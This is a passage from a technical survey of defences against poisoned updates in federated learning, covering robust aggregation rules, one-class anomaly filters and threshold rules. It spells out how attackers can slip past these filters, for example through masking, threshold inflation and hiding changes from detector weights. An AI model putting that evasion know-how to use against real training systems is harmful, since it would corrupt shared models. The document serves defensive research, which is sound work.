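The geometric median has no simple formula, so the coordinator must approximate it. If it stops when the total distance is within a factor 1 + γ of the minimum, the extra error can be as large as γ/(1 − 2α) times the length of the longest update. An attacker can make that length very large, so Chen, Su and Xu discard very long vectors first. They also average the clients' updates in batches before taking the median. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, at least 15 of 25 batches of four contain no malicious clients, and averaging halves the noise in each of those batches.

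### Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues also proposed in 2017, outputs one of the clients' own updates. For each update, the coordinator adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest total. Accomplices who submit distant updates no longer help an attacker, because those updates don't count as neighbours.

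With f = 1, Krum scores each update in the five-client example on its two nearest neighbours. The updates (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.0) tie with scores of 0.03, the other honest updates score 0.07, and (5, −3) scores 60.86. Krum breaks the tie by client number and returns (1, 1).

Krum requires n > 2f + 2 and compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows as n²d. The proof also requires the true gradient to be long compared with the noise. For 100 clients with 10 malicious, the gradient must be at least 20.8 times as long as σ√d, the typical distance of an honest update from the mean. If the two lengths were initially equal, each client would need about 430 times as many examples per gradient to meet this condition.

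Krum can also select a malicious update in high dimensions because noise keeps the honest updates far apart. In the million-parameter example, a malicious update with no noise and a shift of 0.5 is √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12 from each honest update, while the honest updates are 1.41 from each other. The malicious update therefore gets a lower score, and Krum selects it. In the digit experiments of Cao and colleagues, an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 10% to 90%.

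Even when Krum selects an honest update, that update makes a poor centre because it contains all of one client's noise. The other honest updates lie 1.41 from it instead of 1.0, and an attacker who adds honest-looking noise can get a shift about a third larger past the filter. Multi-Krum reduces this problem by averaging several low-scoring updates. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) proves that Krum gives no bounded approximation to the honest clients' geometric median.

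*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares these rules on a common scale. It gives each rule a coefficient κ such that the rule's squared error is at most κ times the honest updates' average squared distance from their mean. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the best possible κ is 0.125. Leaving out constants, κ is 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.13 for Krum, and 1.27 for both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median's κ does not grow with dimension, but this is because the honest updates' spread, which κ multiplies, grows instead.

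Their remedy is nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the coordinator replaces every update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, before applying a rule. In the five-client example, all four honest updates become (1.05, 1.0), while the malicious one becomes (2.08, −0.03). Either median then returns exactly (1.05, 1.0). Mixing lowers κ to the order of f/n for Krum and both medians, but requires comparing all pairs of updates. A hypersphere filter can use the mixed vectors to find its centre, then measure the distance from that centre to each original update.

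### A reference update from trusted data

These rules all need an honest majority among the clients. FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead compares each client's update with a reference update g₀, which the coordinator computes by training on its own root dataset. Google, for instance, had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction.

FLTrust uses angles instead of a radius:

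1. Give each update a trust score of max(0, cos θ), where θ is its angle to g₀.
2. Rescale every update to the length of g₀.
3. Average the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

With g₀ = (1, 1), the malicious update (5, −3) scores 0.24 and the honest ones score at least 0.98. Rescaling turns the malicious update into (1.21, −0.73), and the weighted average is (1.03, 0.88).

Cao and colleagues tested their method with each step removed, using digits distributed unevenly among clients. The full method had an error of 5% to 6% under every attack. Without rescaling, an attack that enlarges a backdoor update raised the error to 94%. Keeping negative weights for updates with negative cosines gave an error of 28% with no attack and at least 90% under attack. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21%, so the clients' updates still helped.

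The weights could favour malicious clients if honest updates are noisy. Suppose 80 honest clients have cosines of 0.1 with g₀, while 20 malicious clients know g₀ and send an equal mixture of it and a perpendicular harmful direction, which gives them cosines of 0.71. The malicious clients then get 64% of the total weight. Cao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that used full knowledge of g₀ to search for harmful updates. It raised the error by only one percentage point, but this result may not hold for noisier updates.

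A coordinator can also centre an ordinary ball on g₀. But if it trains g₀ on only as much data as one client has, g₀ will be as noisy as a client's update and have the same drawback as Krum's choice.

### The tightest group of updates

While designing Krum, Blanchard and colleagues considered a more direct approach that examines every group of n − f updates and picks the one with the smallest diameter. A group's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members. The average of the chosen group can serve as the centre. In the five-client example, the four honest updates have a diameter of 0.36, while every other group of four has one above 5.

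They rejected the idea because it requires too much computation. The number of groups to check is 45 for ten clients with two malicious, 2.1 million for 50 with five, and about 17 trillion for 100 with ten. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, nevertheless used it in a working system, LiuBei, which needs n ≥ 2f + 1. Compared with ordinary TensorFlow, LiuBei lost about 5% accuracy and took about 24% longer to converge, though those figures also include the effect of protecting against malicious servers.

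Attackers can still join the tightest group by leaving out the noise. In the million-parameter example, ten attackers with a shift of 0.9 would be closer to the honest clients than the honest clients are to each other. But they would be only ten of the group's 90 members, so they would move its average by about 0.1.

### Minimum enclosing balls

*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) starts from the guarantee an aggregation rule should give regardless of the data or attack. A traditional requirement is that the output lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, the set of all their weighted averages. A rule can guarantee this only if n > (d + 1)f, where n is the number of clients, f is the number of malicious clients and d is the number of model parameters. For a model with a million parameters, tolerating one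 malicious client would require more than a million clients.

The proposed alternative is the minimum enclosing ball, the smallest ball that contains every honest update. An output is valid if it lies inside this ball, which has centre C* and radius r*. In the five-client example, C* is (1.05, 1.0) and r* is 0.18.

The coordinator doesn't know which clients are honest, so the output has to lie inside the enclosing ball of every group of n − f updates. These balls always share a point when n > (d + 1)f, but otherwise they may not. For example, with nine clients and up to four malicious, three groups of five can have equal enclosing circles that touch in pairs and leave a gap in the middle. Cambus and colleagues state an impossibility result for n ≤ (d + 1)f − d when f ≥ d − 1, but the counts in their proof are correct only in two dimensions. In three, each ball leaves out f + 1 updates instead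 of f.

They therefore relax the requirement and allow the output to be up to c·r* from C*. Their MinMax-MEB rule finds the point that needs the least relaxation:

1. For every group T of n − f updates, compute the minimum enclosing ball, with centre c_T and radius r_T.
2. If any radius is zero, return that ball's centre.
3. Otherwise, return the point y for which the largest value of max(0, ‖y − c_T‖ − r_T)/r_T over all groups is as small as possible.

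The expression in step 3 gives the distance from y to the outside of a ball's surface, as a fraction of that ball's radius. In the five-client example, all the balls overlap, so the rule returns a point within 0.18 of (1.05, 1.0).

When n > 2f, any two groups have at least one update in common, so their balls must meet. The bound on c comes from an unfavourable arrangement in which k + 1 equal balls just touch each other, where k is the smaller of d and the number of groups minus one. Their centres form a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. The middle of that shape is

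√(2k/(k + 1))

radii from each centre, which is a simpler way to write the bound in the paper. It gives 1.155 for three circles and approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 as k grows. The bound is exact in two dimensions and may be too pessimistic in higher ones, because larger sets of balls have to overlap more.

Cambus and colleagues also derive guarantees for existing rules, including the medoid, the client update with the smallest total distance to all the others. For 100 clients, the upper bounds on c are:

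| Rule | Bound on c | 10 malicious | 40 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax-MEB | below √2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average of tightest group | 1 + 2f/(n − f) | 1.22 | 2.33 |
| Geometric median | 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 2.25 | 6 |
| Medoid | (3n − 2f)/(n − 2f) | 3.5 | 11 |

MinMax-MEB is optimal in the worst case, so with 10 malicious clients its true factor can't exceed the 1.22 in the second row. When fewer than about 17% of clients are malicious, averaging the tightest group guarantees a factor below √2. The new rule is more useful when there are many attackers.

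These guarantees rule out a wildly wrong centre, but they still allow one that is wrong enough to let harmful updates through. In the million-parameter example, r* is about 1.0, so a factor of 1.41 allows the centre to be up to about 1.41 away from C*, whereas a well-centred ball can detect a shift of 0.065. A single honest client with an unusual update also increases r*, which increases the permitted error.

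The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Once the coordinator has all the balls, it can find y with standard convex optimisation methods, but there is one ball for every group, or 17 trillion for 100 clients with 10 malicious. Cambus and colleagues identify the number of balls as the bottleneck. They ran no experiments, so the effect of MinMax-MEB on a trained model's accuracy remains unknown.

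### Matching the centre to the setting

For a large population of phones with few expected attackers, a ball around zero is a sensible starting point. It takes little computation and limits how far any one client can move the model. A check on direction can catch reversed updates that fall inside the ball.

With a few dozen to a few hundred clients and no trusted data, nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a median is a good default. For 100 clients and a million parameters, comparing all pairs takes about five billion multiplications, which is manageable on an ordinary computer. If there are too many clients to compare in pairs, the trimmed mean needs less computation and has a κ close to the best possible. Krum is hard to recommend as a centre unless the updates are mixed first.

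A consortium of ten hospitals can examine every group, since there are only 45 if up to two members may be malicious. The bound on c is then 1.40 for MinMax-MEB and 1.5 for the average of the tightest group. The difference is small and experiments are lacking, which favours the simpler rule for now.

A root dataset is the best choice when representative examples are easy to collect, and it is the only one of these options that can provide a useful direction when most clients are malicious. The coordinator should still limit the length of each update, because checking an update's direction does not limit its length.

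After a first pass around the median removes (5, −3), the coordinator can use the mean of the four accepted updates, (1.05, 1.0), as a more precise centre for a second pass. If the same clients return often, it can also use past rounds to reduce the noise in the centre.

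## Learning the boundary from examples of honest updates

A coordinator that has some updates it knows to be honest can fit the centre and radius of a ball together to those examples, then apply the ball to updates it does not trust. This is one-class classification, in which a classifier trains only on normal examples and flags whatever does not resemble them. Researchers developed the main methods for problems such as fraud detection and machine monitoring, and later applied them to federated learning.

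### Fitting the ball

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, look for a small ball that contains most of the examples. With m examples x₁ to xₘ, their method (SVDD) solves

minimise R² + (1/(νm)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack variable ξᵢ is zero for an example inside the ball. For an example outside, it is the amount by which its squared distance from the center exceeds R². The setting ν, between 0 and 1, controls the penalty on that excess.

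If k examples lie outside the ball and it shrinks a little, the first term, R², falls by a small amount δ and the penalty rises by kδ/(νm). Shrinking therefore lowers the total as long as k is below νm. With 100 examples and ν = 0.05, at most five end up outside. In general, ν is an upper limit on the share of training examples outside the ball and a lower limit on the share outside it or exactly on its surface.

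Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, worked out the solution for extreme weights on the slack. If the weight is above 1, the solution is the minimum enclosing ball. If it is below 1/m, the radius is zero, the centre is the plain mean, and the filter rejects every update that differs from the mean.

SVDD gives only weak protection against malicious updates in the training set, although Tax and Duin describe it as robust against outliers there. At the best radius, the objective equals the average of the νm largest squared distances, so the most extreme examples determine the centre. Fitted to all five updates in the five-client example with ν = 0.4, SVDD puts the centre at (2.95, −0.95), as far from the malicious update, (5, −3), as from the most distant honest one. Even the mean, (1.84, 0.2), was closer to the honest group. In a larger set where a tenth of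 the examples are malicious and sit together far away, their combined weight in the centre is 0.1/ν, which is half the total for ν = 0.2, compared with a tenth in the mean. SVDD needs clean examples, and a coordinator without any would do better with the medians of the previous section.

### Curved boundaries and the one-class support vector machine

Tax and Duin also allow boundaries that are not round. They map each example to a new space with a function φ and fit the ball there. The coordinator only has to compute a kernel k(x, y), which gives the inner product of two mapped examples, and not φ itself. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. With this kernel, the boundary in the original space can bend around the data or split into several pieces.

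Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, had already proposed a related method, the one-class support vector machine. It uses a plane instead of a ball, and separates most of the mapped examples from the origin:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νm)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w is a vector perpendicular to the plane, ρ/‖w‖ is the plane's distance from the origin, and ν limits the share of outliers as before. The two methods are equivalent for the Gaussian kernel because k(x, x) = 1, so every mapped example lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a plane and a ball both cut a cap out of that sphere.

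A kernel helps little on raw updates. In the million-parameter example, any two honest updates are about 1.41 apart, so the kernel has nearly the same value for every pair, which leaves no structure for the boundary to fit. A kernel is more useful once the coordinator has reduced each update to a few informative features.

### Deep SVDD and collapse

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the fixed map with a neural network φ(x; W) and trained its weights W to pull normal examples together. Their method, Deep SVDD, minimises

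R² + (1/(νm)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

where the last sum runs over the network's layers and discourages large weights. Training alternates between adjusting W with R fixed and recomputing R. If all the examples are trustworthy, a simpler version leaves out R and minimises the average squared distance to c, plus the same weight term. In both versions, a new example's score is the squared distance between its output and c.

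A network can map every input to c, which makes the radius and the penalties zero but leaves the filter unable to distinguish malicious updates from honest ones. This is called hypersphere collapse. If training can move c, it can easily reach this solution, because a network with all weights at zero gives the same output for every input, and c can move to that output. Ruff and colleagues, who named the problem, therefore run the examples through the network once before Deep SVDD training begins, take the mean output as c, and keep it fixed.

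Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its inputs, allow collapse even when the centre c is fixed. If the layer's weights are all zero, the constants alone can produce c for every input. Activation functions with a non-zero limit can also allow collapse, since a large enough weight pushes them to that limit for every input. Ruff and colleagues therefore left out bias terms and used unbounded activations.

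*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) proposes two ways to prevent collapse while keeping the bias terms, because networks without them may learn poorer features. The first adds a penalty when the outputs in a batch vary too little. The second adds a task in which the network must predict random yes-or-no labels that change at every step. The loss on this task settles at log 2, the value for pure guessing. A collapsed network can also reach log 2, so any protection must come from the noise that the random labels add to training. The variance penalty is easier to trust because it acts on collapse directly.

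Preventing total collapse does not make the learned features useful for security. Suppose a network adds the two entries of each update in the five-client example. The honest updates become 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.1, a tight cluster around 2.05. The malicious update (5, −3) also becomes 2.0, so it passes. Training on honest examples rewards the tight cluster and does not penalize accepting the malicious update.

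The same can happen on a much larger scale. If the first layer has 64 fully connected units, it reduces a million entries to 64 numbers, and an update can change in at least 999,936 independent directions without affecting those numbers. An attacker who knows the weights can remove the part of a harmful change that affects them and usually keep nearly all of the change's length.

### Adding known bad examples

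A hypersphere classifier also trains on examples of what to reject. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduced a version in which the loss for a normal example is still its squared distance from c, but the loss for a known anomaly is the inverse, η/‖φ(x) − c‖², where η sets the weight of the anomalies. The method does not require anomalies to resemble one another, so the loss pushes them away from c without gathering them in one place.

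With (5, −3) as a known bad example and η = 1, the network that adds the entries would have 1/0.05² = 400 added to its loss, and training would move to other weights. Total collapse would make the loss infinite. A coordinator with trusted data can make its own bad examples by flipping labels or reversing updates. These examples cover the attacks the coordinator thought of, but an adaptive attacker will look for a direction the network still ignores.

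### Systems that judge model updates

Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, built an early system around a one-class support vector machine. Their detector looks at how a client's model behaves on public data instead of looking at its parameters:

1. Train a reference model on a trusted public dataset. For each public example, record the activations in the last convolutional layer, along with the input and a predicted probability.
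2. Train the one-class machine, which they call the auditor, on these records.
3. Load each client's parameters into the same network, run held-out public examples through it, and measure what share of the records the auditor flags.
4. Reject the client if that share exceeds h_test + |h_test − h_train|, where the two rates come from the reference model's own held-out and training data.

They tried eight attacks on classifiers for heart recordings and for human activities such as walking and eating. Four corrupted the data, and four altered the parameters, for example by reversing their signs or setting them all to the same number.

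| Data | Threshold | Flagged for honest clients | Flagged for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | 25% | 9.7–22.1% | 47.7–100% |
| Human activities | 30% | 10.0–23.5% | 81.2–100% |

The auditor made no mistakes on whole updates, although it misclassified 1% of individual records for the heart data and 6% for the activity data. But there were only three clients, one of them malicious, so the result covers 32 decisions about honest updates and 16 about malicious ones. Even if those decisions were independent, no errors in 32 would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 9%. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that small amounts of poison could stay under the threshold, especially if many clients coordinate, and that none of their attackers adapted to the auditor.

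Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) brought Deep SVDD to model updates in *Mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning through deep one-class classification*. They use a root dataset to train the classifier on features of honest models' parameters, and add random noise during training to prevent collapse. In experiments on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, the defence compared favourably with five earlier ones against targeted, untargeted and adaptive attacks. It remained robust when more than half the clients were malicious and when clients' data differed greatly. FLTrust, which also uses a root dataset, withstood a malicious majority too, so robustness to malicious majorities probably comes more from the trusted data than from the learned hypersphere.

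*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) removes the central coordinator and lets clients make the decisions on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. Each client trains a judge model on a public dataset. The judge is an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that flags points that can be separated from the rest in a few splits. The training problem is the same as for a hypersphere, although the forest has no centre or radius. The judge's input is 45 numbers that summarise the gradients seen during training. They come from nine statistics per batch, such as the mean, skew and length, each condensed across batches into five numbers.

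Clients cast encrypted votes to choose a judge from the candidates, and they use the winner for all of training. Each client then runs the judge on every update and publishes the results as its votes. An update needs more than half the votes to count. Honest clients all run the same judge on the same public data, so this second vote protects against clients who lie about the result but can't correct the judge's own errors.

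A more serious weakness of the first vote is that clients test the candidates only on clean data and pass each one that raises no alarm. A malicious client could submit a candidate that accepts everything, and it would pass every test.

Carney and colleagues tested the system on cat and dog photographs with 50, 100 and 150 clients. A quarter of the clients were malicious and poisoned 35% of their data by relabelling dogs as cats. After a drop at the fifth epoch (pass through the data), the judge caught about 95% to 100% of malicious updates from the sixth onward. The F1 score, which combines the share of malicious updates caught with the share of flagged updates that are malicious, was mostly 70% to 75%. These figures imply that the judge rejected 19% to 29% of honest updates. The shared model's accuracy still stayed above 98% with up to 35% malicious clients. It is hard to know how much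 the judge contributed to that accuracy without an undefended model for comparison, since averaging alone can offset much of the effect of label flipping.

Neither the auditor nor the FIDELIS judge was tested against a backdoor with a trigger. Both check how a client's model behaves on ordinary public examples, where a well-made backdoor has no unusual effect.

### Hyperspheres for data instead of updates

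Several federated systems with similar names detect anomalous data, such as malicious network traffic, rather than malicious model updates. They train a ball across many clients and assume that the clients are honest. In *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Host Environment Based on Federated Hypersphere Classifier* (2022), only hosts with anomalous samples train the network, using those samples as known bad examples. The other hosts compute only a centre and a radius, and the server combines the results. In *Support Vector Based Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning* (Frasson and Malchiodi, 2024), clients exchange SVDD models. One of the paper's two methods treats a data point as normal if any client's model accepts it, so a single malicious client could disable the detector with a model that accepts everything.

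In *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026) have clients train a shared Deep SVDD model to recognise abnormal traffic, but some clients have malware traffic mixed into their training data. To find those clients, the server measures how far each client's model is from the global one, sorts the distances into two groups, and leaves out the clients in the group with the larger average. A variant uses the radius of each client's own Deep SVDD ball instead of the distance.

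The plain distance worked better than the learned radius. With 100 clients, about 20 of them contaminated, the final detector's F1 scores on three traffic datasets were 0.969, 0.838 and 0.823 with the distance, against 0.968, 0.801 and 0.790 with the radius. The models had only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters and the contamination was accidental, so these results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks on large models. Still, the plain distance seems worth trying before training a network to replace it.

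### How many honest examples are enough?

Ruff and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on about 6,000 images of each digit and 5,000 of each CIFAR-10 class. A digit image contains 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image 3,072, so there were more examples than inputs. They measured the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, which is 50% for guessing. The simpler version of Deep SVDD reached at least 88.5% on every digit. Even with thousands of examples, it reached at most 75.9% on any CIFAR-10 class and only 50.8% on birds. A coordinator with 50 clients and a million parameters has far fewer examples and far more inputs.

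A ball fitted to 50 honest updates in the million-parameter example has its centre close to their mean. That mean contains a fiftieth of each example's noise, so the examples are slightly closer to it than new honest updates will be. The typical distance is √(1 − 1/50) ≈ 0.990 for an example and √(1 + 1/50) ≈ 1.010 for a new honest update. Both distances vary by only about 0.0007, so a ball that just contains all 50 examples will reject practically every later honest update. The limit that ν sets on outliers still holds, because it applies only to the training examples.

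The gap shrinks with more examples and equals one standard deviation at √(2d), or about 1,400 examples. The problem is milder if the effective dimension is 400, since distances then vary by 0.035 anyway. Setting the radius using honest updates not used in the fit also avoids these false alarms.

A network can overfit more severely. Fifty updates with a million entries each are almost certainly linearly independent, so a single linear layer without bias terms can map them all exactly to c, even with the precautions against collapse. If honest updates share a common part of length 0.1, as in the earlier discussion of cosines, the layer with the smallest weights that fits all fifty maps a new honest update only a third of the way from zero to c.

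The coordinator could produce more examples by training repeatedly on random subsets of its root dataset. But fifty runs on the same hundred images are not equivalent to fifty clients, because every run shares the peculiarities of those images. Accepted updates from past rounds are more varied, and 100 rounds of 50 clients would provide 5,000 of them. However, they may include malicious updates that got past the filter, and extreme examples strongly influence the boundary SVDD learns.

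Reducing the input is usually more practical. FIDELIS needs to learn the normal range of 45 numbers instead of millions. Raza and colleagues get thousands of records from a single model by treating each public example as a separate case. This teaches the auditor how one honest model responds to many inputs, but very little about how honest models differ from one another, and the threshold on clients needs to reflect those differences.

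### When the reference data or the training stage changes

A ball trained on reference data is centred on the honest updates that data produces. If clients' data differ from the reference data, their honest updates will be off-centre, and the ball cannot distinguish this from an attack. In the million-parameter example, suppose the reference centre is 0.3 from the clients' true mean. Honest updates will be about √(1 + 0.09) ≈ 1.044 from the centre, and a radius of 1.002 rejects all of them. Widening the radius to about 1.044 accepts most of them, but an attacker whose updates have honest-looking noise can then place their average up to 0.6 from the true mean, on the far side of the reference centre.

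Zhang and colleagues found that their defence still worked with a root dataset that was similar but not identical to the clients' data. How much difference a filter can tolerate will depend on the task. In FIDELIS, the public photographs came from a different collection than the clients', which may account for some of the honest updates the judge rejected. Raza and colleagues consider their method unsuitable where new kinds of data keep appearing, as with rare diseases or rapidly changing viruses.

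*FL-OA* addresses the mismatch from the clients' side by adding a correction to each client's local training, so that honest updates diverge less from one another. A third party that holds a root dataset audits the updates using only the most important parameters. Malicious clients can ignore the correction, but they are easier to detect when honest updates are more alike. The third party's data can still differ from the clients' data, so the root dataset still needs careful selection.

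Honest updates also change during training. They usually become shorter as the model converges, which leaves an old boundary too loose. If the typical honest distance in the running example falls from 1.0 to 0.5 while the radius stays at 1.002, an attacker with honest-looking noise can add a shift of up to √(1.004 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87, compared with the original limit of 0.065. Dividing every update by the round's median length helps with this change in scale, but the typical direction and the pattern of variation can change too.

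A judge that stays fixed throughout training, as in FIDELIS, is therefore risky for a long run. Refitting the boundary every round is safer if the coordinator can generate new reference updates from the current model. Even refitting may not help at the start. Kamiguchi and Nishio found that contaminated and clean clients were about equally far from the global model in early rounds, so their system accepts every client during a warm-up period and excludes clients only afterwards. That is tolerable for accidental contamination, but a deliberate attacker could do damage during the warm-up. A coordinator facing such an attacker should at least clip updates to a fixed length until the learned filter is ready.

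## Setting the radius: false alarms against missed attacks

The radius R is a cut-off on each update's distance from the centre, Dᵢ = ‖gᵢ − c‖. A learned filter needs a similar cut-off on its score, and the same rules can set either one.

### Four threshold rules

Honest updates change in length during training, so most filters recompute R in every round from that round's distances. The most familiar rule uses their mean and standard deviation:

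1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the n distances.
2. Set R to the mean plus λ standard deviations, where λ is a number the coordinator chooses, usually between 1 and 3.
3. Reject every update with Dᵢ > R.

A more robust version uses medians:

1. Find the median distance.
2. Find how far each distance is from that median, ignoring the sign, and take the median of these differences. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
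3. Set R to the median plus λ × 1.4826 × MAD, and reject as before.

The factor 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. Half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826 (*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, 2026). Some filters leave the factor out, so the same λ gives a lower threshold. *TinyGuard* (2026) sets its threshold at the median plus 2 to 3 plain MADs. If the distances are normally distributed, that is 1.35 to 2.02 standard deviations above the median, which rejects 8.9% to 2.2% of honest clients.

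The interquartile rule, familiar from boxplots, sets R = Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted distances. If the distances are normally distributed, this radius is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and rejects 0.35% of honest clients.

A coordinator with known honest examples can instead choose a false positive rate, say 2%, and set R to the value that 2% of the honest distances exceed. If R is the largest of m honest distances, a new honest distance from the same distribution exceeds it with probability 1/(m + 1). A rate of 2% therefore requires at least 49 examples, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

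Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, combined this approach with the MAD. Their server trains each client's model for 12 steps to do worse on ten clean images and measures how much its error rises. The client's score is the number of scaled MADs by which this rise exceeds the round's median. They set the threshold at 2.03, which 2% of scores exceeded in attack-free runs. With four malicious clients among 20, the detector rejected 1.65% of honest updates and 95.2% of malicious ones.

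The threshold may not suit another task. When Kim and colleagues moved the detector to a different dataset and network without recalibrating it, backdoors succeeded 26% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% in the original setting.

### False positives when nobody attacks

The false positive rate of the mean-based rule depends on the shape of the honest distribution:

| λ | Honest updates rejected if distances are normal | Upper limit for any distribution |
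|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10% |

The last column is 1/(1 + λ²), from Cantelli's inequality. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses this inequality to justify a threshold of this form without assuming a normal distribution. Among 100 honest clients, a three-sigma rule rejects on average one every seven or eight rounds if distances are normal, but it could reject up to ten per round if they are not.

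*Kick Bad Guys Out!* argues that distances are approximately normally distributed because each one combines a very large number of parameters. This averaging smooths out noise within a client's update but not differences between clients' data, which can give the distances a long upper tail. A coordinator should therefore measure the false positive rate in attack-free rounds instead of calculating it from a normal distribution.

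Even a normal distribution produces some large values. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, calculate that the largest of 40 normal observations is at least three standard deviations above the mean 5.3% of the time, rising to 12.6% for 100 observations. They recommend conservative rules for discarding data and much looser ones for flagging values to investigate. A filter can follow this advice by using two radii, clipping updates beyond the smaller one and rejecting only those beyond the larger.

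### How attackers move the threshold

A threshold computed from the current round's updates depends partly on the attackers' updates. Suppose eight honest clients are at distances 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 1.01, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06 from the centre, and two malicious clients are both at 3.0.

| Rule | Radius | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 3.93 | 0 of 2 |
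| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 3.09 | 0 of 2 |
| Median plus 3 scaled MADs | 1.19 | 2 of 2 |
| Interquartile rule | 1.18 | 2 of 2 |

All four rules accept every honest update, but the malicious ones raise the mean and standard deviation so much that they end up inside the ball. Moving them further out doesn't expose them, since even at a distance of 3,000 they would be only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Statisticians call this masking, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists it among the problems of outlier tests.

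A lone attacker can also mask itself in a small round. According to the website Statistics By Jim, no value in a sample of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For ten clients this limit is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule cannot reject any of them.

In larger rounds, a three-sigma rule can never reject more than 10% of the clients. This limit follows from Cantelli's inequality, which also holds when the mean and standard deviation are computed from the round's own distances. If exactly 10% of the clients are malicious and all lie at the same large distance, the rule rejects none of them.

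This helps to explain an odd result in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, which calls its filter a three-sigma rule but found that λ = 0.5 worked best of six values from 0.5 to 3. Four of the ten clients in the test were malicious. If four attackers are equally distant, their distance can be at most 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so any larger λ would miss them all. But λ = 0.5 also rejects about 31% of honest clients in an attack-free round with normally distributed distances. The filter avoids most of that loss by running only when an earlier check raises an alarm.

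Hallaji and colleagues tested λ = 1, 2 and 3 in a filter based on model behaviour. The server feeds random noise into each client's model and records the activations in its layers. A small network trained to reconstruct the global model's activations then reconstructs the client's, and its reconstruction error is the client's score. They chose λ = 2 because raising λ from 1 to 2 greatly reduced false alarms, while raising it to 3 led to many more missed attacks.

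The tests of the full system used 50 clients, up to ten of them malicious. With λ = 2, the rule always rejects fewer than 20% of clients, so it cannot catch all ten in one round. If all ten had the same large error, it would catch none. A similar limit may explain some of the missed attacks at λ = 3, where the rule can reject at most five of 50 clients. Hallaji and colleagues name stronger adaptive attackers and extreme data imbalance as open problems. The adaptive attackers in their test did not know how the server's defence worked.

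Medians limit this inflation but don't prevent it. If malicious clients all sit above the honest ones, the median moves up and so does the MAD. For normal honest distances and λ = 3, the effect on the threshold is:

| Malicious clients | Threshold, in honest standard deviations above the honest mean |
|---|---|
| none | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 4.5 |
| 40% | 9.6 |

Attackers who know the rule can place all their updates just below the raised threshold. They can also lower the threshold so that the filter rejects honest updates. If 40% of clients are malicious and send updates at exactly the honest median distance, the MAD shrinks, the threshold falls to 0.94 standard deviations, and the filter rejects about 17% of honest updates. This opposite problem, flagging good observations as outliers, is called swamping.

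*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a two-pass rule that reduces threshold inflation. The rule removes the outliers found in a first pass, recomputes the median and MAD, and never lets the new threshold fall below half of the old one. In the 20% case, the first pass would remove attackers at ten standard deviations and the threshold would return to about 3, but attackers at 4.4 standard deviations would survive both passes.

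The MAD can also be zero when at least half of the scores are identical, which is plausible if the score is a change in accuracy on a small test set. Kim and colleagues then switch to the standard deviation, but a single attacker can inflate it, so a fixed minimum value would be safer.

The interquartile rule fails with fewer attackers. With three malicious clients among ten, Q3 is a malicious client's distance, and the rule accepts all three. The current round's attackers can move all four thresholds except the quantile of known honest distances, which depends on clean and up-to-date examples.

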